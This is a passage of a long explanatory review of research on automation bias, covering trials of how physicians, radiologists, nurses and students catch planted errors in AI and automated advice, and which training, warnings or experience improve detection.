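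The averages can't confirm that cases with correct advice were unaffected, but the spread of the scores gives indirect evidence. According to the trial's abstract, the spread (standard deviation) was 19.7 points in the group with accurate advice and 30.5 in the group with errors. If the errors had lowered every score by a similar amount, the spread would have been about the same in both groups. The larger spread in the group with errors is consistent with large losses on some cases and little change on others.

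The calculation can go one step further. Suppose that the clean cases in the second group had the same average and spread as the first group's cases. The flawed cases must then have averaged about 62% (before adjustment), and their standard deviation *s* follows from

30.5² = ½ × 19.7² + ½ × *s*² + 11.6²,

where 11.6 is half the unadjusted gap between clean and flawed cases. This gives *s* of about 35 points. With an average of 62%, a spread that wide means that some answers were nearly perfect and others were very poor. The 28-point loss is therefore an average over physicians who escaped the error and physicians whose reasoning it badly damaged.

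Some physicians avoided the flawed advice because they didn't consult ChatGPT. If this 30% lost no points, the others must have lost about 40 points on each case with flawed advice (28 ÷ 0.7). This estimate is rough because a physician might have opened the advice for some cases and not for others.

The 28-point estimate assumes that the clean cases were unaffected, but a physician who spotted the invented electromyogram might have distrusted the next recommendation even though it was right. Part of the 14-point gap would then come from false rejections on clean cases, and the loss on the flawed cases would be smaller than 28 points.

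The 28-point gap also compares flawed advice with accurate advice, so it doesn't directly measure how flawed advice compares with no AI. Accurate advice probably raised the first group's scores, so part of the gap is help that the second group didn't get. In the first trial, trained physicians without an LLM averaged 42.6%, well below the 62% estimated here for cases with flawed advice. But the physicians and perhaps the cases differed, so this doesn't mean wrong advice is better than none. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from the harm done by wrong advice and how much from the lack of accurate advice.

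Bihorac describes another experiment, from 2023, that did measure the loss from an unaided baseline. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, and accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. The 11.3 and 28 figures start from different baselines and come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that training makes clinicians more gullible.

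### Does the trial prove that training is useless?

The newsletter AI-Rx draws such a conclusion from the second trial, arguing that automation bias is a neurobiological problem, more fundamental than a lack of knowledge, and that telling physicians to verify everything doesn't overcome it. It also attributes the 14-point drop to AI exposure and calls the lower-scoring physicians the AI-assisted group. But both groups had AI advice available, and they differed only in whether some of it was wrong.

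The larger difficulty is that both groups had also taken the course. The trial measures the harm that remains after training. To find the effect of training, one would have to know how much harm the same errors would have done to similar physicians who hadn't taken it. Three invented possibilities all fit the published result:

| Loss without the course | Loss with the course (measured) | Effect of the course |
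|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 14 points | Halved the loss |
| 14 points | 14 points | None |
| 7 points | 14 points | Doubled the loss |

A course could widen the gap without making anyone's diagnoses worse, as in the last row. Suppose untrained physicians score 75% with accurate advice and 65% with flawed advice, a gap of 10 points. The course teaches physicians to use ChatGPT more effectively and to check it a little better, so those who take it score 85% and 71%. Both scores are higher, but the gap has grown to 14 points. Even with untrained physicians for comparison, the gap alone would be misleading.

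The trial shows that a 20-hour general course is not enough to make physicians safe from bad advice, and most of the courses described earlier are much shorter. This result does not give hospitals a reason to cancel training, however. As Bihorac correctly points out, everyone in the trial took the course, so nobody can tell how much it helped.

The trial may also have been poorly suited to detecting the course's benefits. If physicians read fixed recommendations, as the planted errors imply, they couldn't use what they had learned about prompting, ask ChatGPT where the electromyogram came from, or start a new conversation to see whether it gave the same diagnosis. Half of the advice in that group was wrong, so a physician who noticed one error had good reason to suspect the rest. At work, errors would be rarer and easier to miss, but the physician could also examine the patient, order a test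 or ask a colleague.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to take an AI-literacy course or no course, then compared how they handled wrong advice. Most related studies teach every participant. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students hear a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then work through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. The exercise can show how trained students behave, but not how they would have behaved without the lecture. Testing physicians before and after a course has a similar weakness if they may use AI only in the second test, because either the course or the software could explain a change, and only a trial that randomly assigns the training could separate their effects.

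### Is it automation bias, or just wrong information?

Another objection to the second trial is that its planted errors might have misled physicians even if they had not come from an AI, just as a colleague's misleading remark or a mistake in a referral letter can. If so, the result may have little to do with AI in particular.

The researchers' conclusion that the errors worked "by inducing automation bias" goes beyond their evidence. Automation bias involves too little checking, and the trial recorded physicians' diagnoses but not how carefully they checked the AI's advice. A physician might have carefully compared the ALS suggestion with the case notes and still found it convincing. No group received the same wrong text under a colleague's name either, so the trial could not show whether physicians would have followed a colleague's advice as often.

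Other research also suggests that wrong advice can mislead physicians whatever its source. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis*, a review of AI in Alzheimer's disease, cites a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. According to the review, this is because a suggestion makes people favour information that confirms it.

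The invented electromyogram strengthens the objection further, because it is a false statement about the patient as well as a bad judgement about the diagnosis. A physician who believed the test had taken place would have had some reason to consider ALS. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first without an LLM and then with its help. When the LLM gave wrong advice with a source that physicians judged to support it, they kept their own correct answer much less often (35% of the time, compared with 92%). Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think its source supported it. Still, the result fits the idea that apparent evidence persuades people more than the fact that the advice came from a machine.

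Wrong advice from an LLM might be worse than wrong advice from a colleague because LLMs write so fluently and confidently. Sánchez calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The second trial didn't test it either.

The objection matters little to a hospital that wants to know whether its physicians will catch an LLM's errors, because a physician's mistake affects a patient with myasthenia gravis the same way whatever caused it. It matters more when the hospital designs a course. If wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source, lessons on how LLMs work may help less than practice in making a diagnosis before reading anyone else's, or in checking each stated finding against the patient's record. If physicians are misled because they defer to the LLM, they may need to see it make mistakes, a kind of training that other experiments have tested.

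### A warning light for trained physicians

The third trial kept the training the same and changed what physicians saw on screen. Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a warning system (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, preprint, June 2026). Both groups worked through six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in the recommendations. As before, physicians could choose whether to consult the advice.

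The warning had two parts. One told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, so that they would expect some mistakes. The other gave each recommendation its own accuracy rating and a coloured light. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registration, explains how the researchers planned to choose the colour:

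1. Three LLMs from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The system takes the average of the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three ratings are 90%, 75% and 60%. The average is 75%, below 80%, so the light is red. Even when the light is green, the screen still shows a standard warning that AI can make mistakes.

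Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points per case. The result shows that physicians could still improve after training, and that a change to the software could achieve some of that improvement without more training.

The third trial used a different model and different physicians from the second, and it had no group that received accurate advice throughout, so it doesn't show that the warnings recovered half of the 14 points lost in the second trial. It also tested both parts of the warning together, so either part might account for most of the effect. A red light on a correct recommendation could have led physicians to reject it, and the overall score combines any such losses with the gains.

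The physicians may not have become better at spotting errors themselves. A light that turns red when other models rate the advice as doubtful is a second AI recommendation, so a physician who follows it is still relying on AI, though on a better system. This can protect patients as long as the light is correct. But if the light is green beside a wrong diagnosis, a physician who has learned to rely on it may check the diagnosis less than before.

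Planted errors are also likely to be the easiest kind for such a system to catch. The researchers inserted mistakes into the text and had GPT-5.1 help rate the result. A model that would have given the right diagnosis itself would probably rate an altered recommendation as doubtful. But when a model makes its own mistake, it may assign high confidence to the wrong answer, and other models trained on similar material may give the same answer. The light would then fail to warn physicians when they most need it. Before relying on such warnings, a hospital would need to see how they perform on the software's own errors.

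## Which ways of training help people catch a machine's errors?

None of the three Pakistani trials varied the training. Several psychology experiments did, though mostly outside medicine, with students operating a simulated aircraft or spacecraft. Those tasks are very different from hospital work, but the researchers planted errors in them, so they could count the participants who noticed.

### Warnings, failures and feedback

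The simplest method is to tell people that the machine can fail. A warning may change what they believe about the machine, but they still have to act on that belief when a plausible recommendation appears, perhaps weeks later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), describe how experience with the machine makes this harder. Each correct recommendation raises a user's trust, so the user checks a little less. Because the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens, and checking even less seems safe.

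Trainers can also let people experience the machine's failures during practice. Reichenbach and colleagues expected a failure to lower trust and make the user check more. Seeing a failure may also show the trainee what a wrong recommendation looks like and which information would have exposed it. Practice in which the machine is always right could raise trust and make users check less. Dratsch and colleagues opened their mammogram experiment with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a vendor's demonstration with well-chosen cases might have the same effect by accident.

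Feedback on people's own decisions gives them a reason to change that a general warning doesn't. A radiologist might learn, for example, that she accepted six of the AI's ten wrong marks. If she also learns that she rejected a third of the right marks, she knows to be less suspicious of marks like those. A warning may only make people readier to object to everything, whereas feedback on particular cases could improve their ability to tell wrong from right, which signal detection theory calls d′. That is a reasonable expectation, but none of the experiments described below tested feedback by itself.

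### Instructions in a flight simulator

Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes two experiments that show the effects instructions can have. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. An automated monitor announced when a gauge or a point on the map needed a response and what that response should be. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch a wrong directive by checking the relevant gauge or the map.

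In the first experiment, with 80 students, errors remained after a simple warning. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.2. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong directives.

These students underestimated the monitor's reliability and still failed to check it. They guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, but this belief may not have been the cause, since students who check more often also discover more of the monitor's mistakes.

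In the second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of instruction. Skitka's team told all of them that the monitor was not always accurate. The team told one group that they could verify its directives, and the other two groups that they had to. It also told one of these two groups that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid both.

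| Instruction | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 | 36% |
| You must verify | 3.31 | 45% |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 | 57% |

The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instruction. Skitka reports that it also reduced them more than simply telling people to verify, but this second comparison is less certain. If each instruction went to 32 pairs or individuals, the reported averages and spreads imply that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

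None of the instructions reduced omission errors; students missed about 1.9 of the six unannounced events whichever version they had heard. Neither having a partner nor seeing the word "Verify" on screen next to each directive made a difference to either kind of error. The word appeared beside both right and wrong directives, so it did not help students decide which ones to doubt.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). This is probably because people who have learned about commission errors can check the gauge each time the monitor tells them to press a button. To avoid omission errors, they have to keep checking the gauges without a prompt. They had been told to do this, but the joystick still took most of their attention.

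### Failures in a simulated spacecraft

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied what happens when people experience failures firsthand. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within safe limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appears for ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers could see what people checked as well as what they decided.

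In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning with a warning plus experience. They recruited 24 engineering students and dropped one who hadn't followed the instructions. The experiment took two four-hour sessions:

1. On the first day, everyone practised finding and repairing faults by hand.
2. On the second day, everyone learned to use the aid and heard that it could fail, so they should cross-check it.
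3. During practice with ten faults, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. The experimenter gave these students feedback on which faults they had detected.
4. In the test, which lasted 100 minutes, 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
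|---|---|---|
| Pieces of information requested per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Students who had experienced missed alarms were far better at catching the first one in the test. The percentages suggest that two of these eleven students overlooked it, compared with eight of ten in the other group. With so few people the estimate is rough, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Skitka's instructions had failed to reduce this kind of error. However, the students may have learned as much from the experimenter's comments as from the missed alarms.

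The students who had only heard the warning improved after the aid first failed, and by its second missed alarm they did almost as well as those who had practiced with failures. Practice therefore taught people what they would otherwise have learned from the aid's first failure on the job. This is valuable in a hospital, where that first failure affects a patient.

Clinicians may also never learn the lesson at work. When a student overlooked a fault, conditions in the cabin went far outside the safe range, which probably made the mistake obvious within minutes. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer that the software didn't mark may hear about it years later, or never. This makes practice on cases with known answers more important in medicine than it was in the simulator.

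### People check what they have seen fail

As the last row of that table shows, students who had experienced missed alarms were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. They watched the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm, but once it named a fault, they checked its diagnosis no more thoroughly than the other students did.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, also with 24 participants, tested the effect of showing people the opposite kind of failure. As Bahner and colleagues summarise it, one group saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while a control group was only told that failures were possible. The group that had seen wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system any more often while the aid raised no alarm.

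| Failure in training | Checking while there is no alarm | Checking of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | More | No change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No change | More |

In both experiments, people learned to check the function they had seen fail. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable in principle, because people can then trust the reliable parts of a system while doubting the others. They also note that an older study found that distrust spread from one function to another, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. They conclude that trainees need to experience failures of every function the machine performs.

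If a course on image-reading software shows radiologists only false marks, because these are easy to see and discuss, it may do little to help them find the cancers that the software leaves unmarked, which were the ones readers missed in the eye-tracking study. A sepsis course built around false alarms would have the same gap, since nurses also need practice with patients who are getting worse without an alert.

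Language models make this harder because they can be used for many different tasks. A physician who has practised spotting invented test results might not think to check a drug dose. Trainers could include several kinds of error, but the Berlin experiments don't show how similar two errors must be for practice on one to help with the other.

The simulator's actual error rates are not much use to a hospital. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the earlier experiment and 75% in the one with missed alarms. Training alone can't explain that difference, so something else about the set-up must have mattered too. Even if everyone who erred in the earlier experiment had been in the half without experience of failures, that half's error rate would have been about 42%,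 still well below 75%.

### One failure, and the next two hours

Reichenbach and colleagues tested a much smaller amount of experience with 88 engineering students, divided into four groups of 22. To take part, students had to pass a test of finding faults without the aid. The researchers told everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. The aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong for two of the groups and correct for the other two. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one, and the researchers counted who accepted it.

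| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single earlier failure reduced commission errors from 20% to 5%. This is encouraging, but the result is based on 11 errors in total. If one more person in the groups with an earlier failure had accepted the wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

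The experiment also offers some evidence on how long the effect lasts. The researchers followed the two longer groups through four 30-minute blocks. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The effect on checking did not fade in the same way. Over the whole two hours, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others.

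Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust, but their error counts support this less than the clicks do. After 5 correct diagnoses, none of the 22 people who had seen an early failure made an error, against 6 of the 22 who had not. After 20, the counts were nearly equal, at 2 and 3 of 22. The benefit may have faded, or the groups may have been too small to show it. Either way, two hours is very short compared with the yearly retraining that hospitals tend to plan, and a clinician might see 20 correct recommendations in a morning.

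Checking more isn't always enough. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six hadn't looked at everything they needed to, but five had. When the researchers asked those five what they had seen, four couldn't report it correctly, and three of the four said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Only one knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway.

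Teaching people where to look would not have helped those five. Trainers might do better to have people say what they see before accepting a recommendation, for example by reading out the nitrogen flow or describing the unmarked part of a mammogram. The experiment didn't test this, but it would at least make inattentive checking harder.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". However, the paper by Reichenbach and colleagues, which Manzey co-wrote the same year, suggests that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

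The two statements are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, because nobody in this research has eliminated automation bias. Skitka's best-instructed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked nearly a fifth of those in the test. Hospitals therefore cannot expect a course to make their clinicians immune.

If the sentence means that training makes no difference, the evidence contradicts it. The research on instructions available by 2010 included experiments led by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In the one with 144 students, an explanation reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so it supports the claim about automation bias only for omission errors. The Berlin experiment with missed alarms, published two years before the review, found that a different method greatly reduced omission errors.

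Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center in which pairs of pilots still showed automation bias. This is good evidence that professional experience and a second pilot don't remove the bias. But pilots' ordinary training isn't designed to counter it, so their errors don't show that training designed to do so would fail.

A fairer summary is that some training reduces some errors for at least a short time. This is more useful to hospitals than the review's sentence because it prompts them to ask which errors a course covers.

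### An exercise with 185 medical students

These experiments used engineering students and volunteers from university courses, and they made checking unusually easy. The gauges in Skitka's simulator were always right. The Berlin participants had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and Reichenbach and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis often has only ambiguous evidence to check it against, and a junior doctor may not be able to reach the right answer alone. Practice with failures might lead that doctor to check more but not to check any better.

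*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, published in July 2026, comes closer to clinical work. After the introductory lecture, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. They also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them.

| Change in accuracy after using the chatbot | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 65 | 35% |
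| No change | 94 | 51% |
| Worse | 26 | 14% |

The chatbot harmed about two students for every five it helped. The weakest students gained the most. Some of that gain would be expected even without AI, because students who did badly at first had the most room to improve and may have benefited from a second look at the case.

Students whose accuracy had changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy had stayed the same. The researchers take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, consistent with automation bias. The ratings don't quite show that, because students rated only how much the AI had influenced them. A student who reported a strong influence after changing a right answer to a wrong one was correct. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have needed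 to ask them whether the AI had made their answer better or worse.

The result still matters for teaching because courses often encourage clinicians to reflect on how far AI has shaped their thinking. A clinician who does this honestly will notice that the AI changed the diagnosis, but will not learn whether the change was a mistake unless somebody tells them the right answer.

The researchers recommend combining lectures and practice cases with a teacher-led debriefing, which could provide that feedback. They piloted only the lecture and the case, so the debriefing is a proposal. DEFT-AI is also a proposal, as are Burk-Rafel and Wachter's simulated cases with built-in errors. The Berlin results make both more plausible, but they don't show that either would raise a clinician's detection rate.

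### What more suspicion could cost

Neither Skitka's training experiment nor the Berlin experiments with missed alarms and early failures report how often participants rejected correct advice, so they measure only part of oversight quality.

Even a small rise in false rejections could outweigh the benefit, because most recommendations are right. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and training raises a clinician's detection rate by 16 percentage points, the improvement that Reichenbach and colleagues found. The clinician now catches eight more errors. But each one-point rise in the false rejection rate means rejecting 9.5 more of the 950 right recommendations. The training does more good than harm only if

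rise in false rejection rate < gain in detection rate × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) × *h*,

where *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *h* is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Largest acceptable rise if both mistakes are equally bad | If accepting a wrong one is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
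| 1% | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 0.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 30% | 6.9 points | 69 points |

The bottom row has the same share of wrong suggestions as the main set in the 2023 mammogram experiment. Training that looks worthwhile in a laboratory when the software is wrong that often could do net harm in a clinic where it is nearly always right.

More checking does not necessarily lead to more false rejections, however. In the Berlin simulator, someone who checked a correct diagnosis would normally find that the data agreed with it. The students who had seen an early failure came to trust the aid again but kept checking it, and they did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis. This is close to what a hospital would want. Experiencing missed alarms during training had a clearer drawback, since students then requested about a third more information during quiet periods. This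 extra monitoring may have worsened their performance on two side tasks, for which Bahner and colleagues give no results.

Medical evidence is less clear-cut. A radiologist who takes a second look at a healthy breast may find a shadow that seems suspicious and call the woman back unnecessarily. If every recommendation in a practice set is wrong, a trainee can get full marks by rejecting them all. Practice sets should therefore contain plenty of right recommendations as well as wrong ones, and trainees should hear about both kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one.

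## Do seniority, certificates or experience with AI predict better detection?

Balanced practice sets take work to build, but a hospital already knows how senior its clinicians are, which certificates they hold and sometimes which AI tools they have used. If any of these facts predicted who rejects wrong advice, the hospital could use it to decide who should work alone with a tool and who needs more training first.

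### Seniority

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant looked at three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand and decided whether each showed an abnormality. They decided first without help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations in the study.

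When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the radiographers 14.7. The qualified radiographers therefore lost less from bad advice and gained at least as much from good advice.

These differences are uncertain, however, because the percentages are averages across examinations, and only about four radiographers gave a final answer on each examination that the AI got wrong. If the individual decisions are pooled instead, the students were right in 81 of 146 decisions before they saw any AI feedback and 26 of 53 after the verdict, a drop of about 6 points. The radiographers were right in 66 of 109 decisions before and 22 of 39 after, a drop of about 4. Pooling therefore reduces the difference between the two groups' drops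 from five points to two. Neither calculation is ideal, because participants answered once per image at first and once per examination at the end. Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between students and radiographers in any condition, but students said the AI's verdict had changed their minds in 33% of responses, compared with 19% for radiographers.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger association in breast imaging. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) read 15 written cases and chose what to do next for each patient, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. ChatGPT had invented the cases, and two breast radiologists had checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and half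 of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their last two and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| Residents | Right choice when the estimate was right | Right choice when the estimate was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced residents did better than the early-stage group both when the estimates were wrong and when they were right. If a right choice despite a wrong estimate counts as a detection, and a wrong choice despite a right estimate counts as a false rejection, d′ (the ability to tell wrong advice from right) is about 2.6 for the advanced group and 0.6 for the early-stage group.

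Dusunceli Atman and colleagues summarise the difference between advanced and early-stage residents as an odds ratio of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.3. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If early-stage residents followed wrong estimates half the time, their odds would be 1 and those of advanced residents would be 0.09, which means following wrong estimates about 8% of the time. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 3% to 23%. Even 23% would be a large improvement, but the estimate comes from only ten people in each group, who read descriptions of images rather than the images themselves.

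Much of the difference probably reflects knowledge of breast imaging. Even when the AI's estimate was right, early-stage residents put 44% of cancers in the right BI-RADS group, compared with 84% for advanced residents. People who struggle to classify a cancer even with correct advice are poorly equipped to notice when the advice is wrong. But knowledge wasn't always enough. When residents classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the management that fitted the estimate 19% of the time.

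Pesapane and colleagues also grouped their readers by experience. According to AuntMinnieEurope, when radiologists saw wrong advice before giving their own answer, the least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. There were only six readers, two at each level. If each level had a third of the 180 cases, the least experienced followed wrong advice 25 times and the most experienced 18 times, a difference that one unusually trusting junior could explain.

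Adding heatmaps to the AI's advice may have helped the juniors more than years of practice would. With heatmaps, their rate fell to 20.0%, lower than the most experienced readers' rate without them. But the readers had seen the same mammograms in two earlier rounds, so familiarity may have contributed. In the radiography study, by contrast, participants became less accurate on abnormal examinations after seeing heatmaps.

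All three studies are consistent with the 2023 mammogram experiment, in which experience helped but even the most senior readers were often misled. A hospital can reasonably consider seniority when deciding who works alone with a tool, but it would be unwise to excuse senior staff from testing.

### Certificates and completed training

The largest study of whether a certificate predicts better detection is *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues. They asked 210 nurses and physicians in Germany to judge from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge of chronic wounds. Participants judged six images alone and then six with an AI recommendation. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that this could happen.

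People with a certificate in wound care followed 29% of the wrong recommendations on average, and people without one followed 46%. The gap was still 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 19.6) after Kücking and colleagues adjusted for profession, age, gender, how useful people thought the software was, and how well they had done on the six unaided images. With 210 participants, this estimate is more stable than those from the radiology studies.

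However, the certificate is evidence of training in wound care, not in AI. Unaided skill had a similar association with detection. After adjustment, people who judged all six of the first images correctly followed wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often than people who judged three correctly. The study does not report how often people rejected correct recommendations, so it measures only half of oversight quality.

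Nurses followed 39% of the wrong recommendations and physicians 38%, but after adjustment, physicians did 9 points better. More of the nurses probably held the wound certificate, which would have hidden the difference in the unadjusted averages.

Even the certificate is a weak predictor of how well a particular person will do, because scores varied widely within each group. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen certificate holder would do better than a randomly chosen colleague without one about seven times in ten. Each score is based on only three wrong recommendations, so luck explains some of this overlap. A manager who relied on the certificate alone would still often pick the wrong person.

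*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a large effect of training. The 21 participants read children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For half of the decisions, software underlined relevant behaviour in the text and suggested a diagnosis.

| Participants | Correct when the software was right | Correct when the software was wrong |
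|---|---|---|
| Had not completed training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Had completed training | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

"Training" here means medical training. The first row covers people such as medical students and residents, and none of the 21 participants had any formal education in AI. Because the abstract contrasts "trainees" with "trained clinicians" and then recommends AI literacy training, a hurried reader could easily mistake the table for evidence in favor of AI courses. AI literacy training may be sensible, but the study didn't test it.

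The 0% comes from only four decisions, and a group with a true rate of 60% could plausibly produce it. The true rate behind the 67% could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The wrong suggestions also concerned only two children, and in one case the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, which contradicted the software. Leroy and colleagues found a statistically significant interaction, meaning that the effect of the software's mistakes differed between the two groups. They suggest that experienced clinicians were usefully sceptical, perhaps to the point of rejecting good advice. That may be right, but the groups differed by only two decisions when the software was correct.

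### Prior use of AI

Clinicians who have used AI at work may have seen it fail, and the Berlin experiments suggest that seeing failures makes people check more. But these clinicians may also have seen it succeed hundreds of times, which could make them check less.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* provides some data on this from a trial designed for another purpose, to test whether hiding an AI's unreliable predictions would protect clinicians from them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians across nine US states, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or some combination of these, and each condition needs a different treatment.

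The clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six had at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as unreliable, and nearly all of these predictions were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every prediction or a message saying that the model "defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. Overall, treatment accuracy on those conditions was 62% without AI, 50% when clinicians saw the unreliable predictions and 55% when the software withheld them.

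Afterwards, the researchers split the results by whether clinicians had used such tools before.

| Treatment accuracy | Had used a tool (78 clinicians) | Had not (181 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61% | 64% |
| Bad predictions shown | 52% | 52% |
| Bad predictions withheld | 61% | 55% |

Bad AI predictions lowered performance to 52% both among clinicians who had used AI before and among those who had not. The inexperienced group fell further, by 12 points compared with 9, only because it had started higher. On these figures, a clinician's past use of AI would not have helped a hospital predict how well they would do when the AI was wrong.

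Experience was associated with a smaller rise in missed treatment when the software withheld its predictions. Compared with working without AI, the rate of failing to treat conditions that needed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among inexperienced clinicians and by 2 points among experienced ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though every clinician in that group had first ticked a statement that the withheld prediction could be positive or negative and that they should make their own assessment.

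Clinicians counted as "AI-experienced" if they said they had interacted with "a clinical decision support tool" in practice, which could include an ordinary drug alert with no AI in it. Of the 78 who said yes, 27 used such a tool only rarely, and three said in their next answer that they never did.

The display was assigned at random but experience wasn't, and the experienced group was also older, more often male and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession alone could have affected the comparison, since bad predictions lowered physicians' accuracy by 10 points and the other clinicians' by 18. Jabbour and colleagues treat these subgroup comparisons as exploratory and didn't test them for statistical significance, because the groups were too small.

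### Why a good predictor may be a poor reason to buy a course

Suppose a hospital has 100 nurses. Half are keen and careful and catch 70% of an AI's errors, and the other half catch 50%. The hospital offers a voluntary course that has no effect, and the keen nurses are more likely to sign up.

| | Took the course | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Keen nurses (catch 70%) | 40 | 10 |
| Other nurses (catch 50%) | 10 | 40 |
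| Average detection rate | 66% | 54% |

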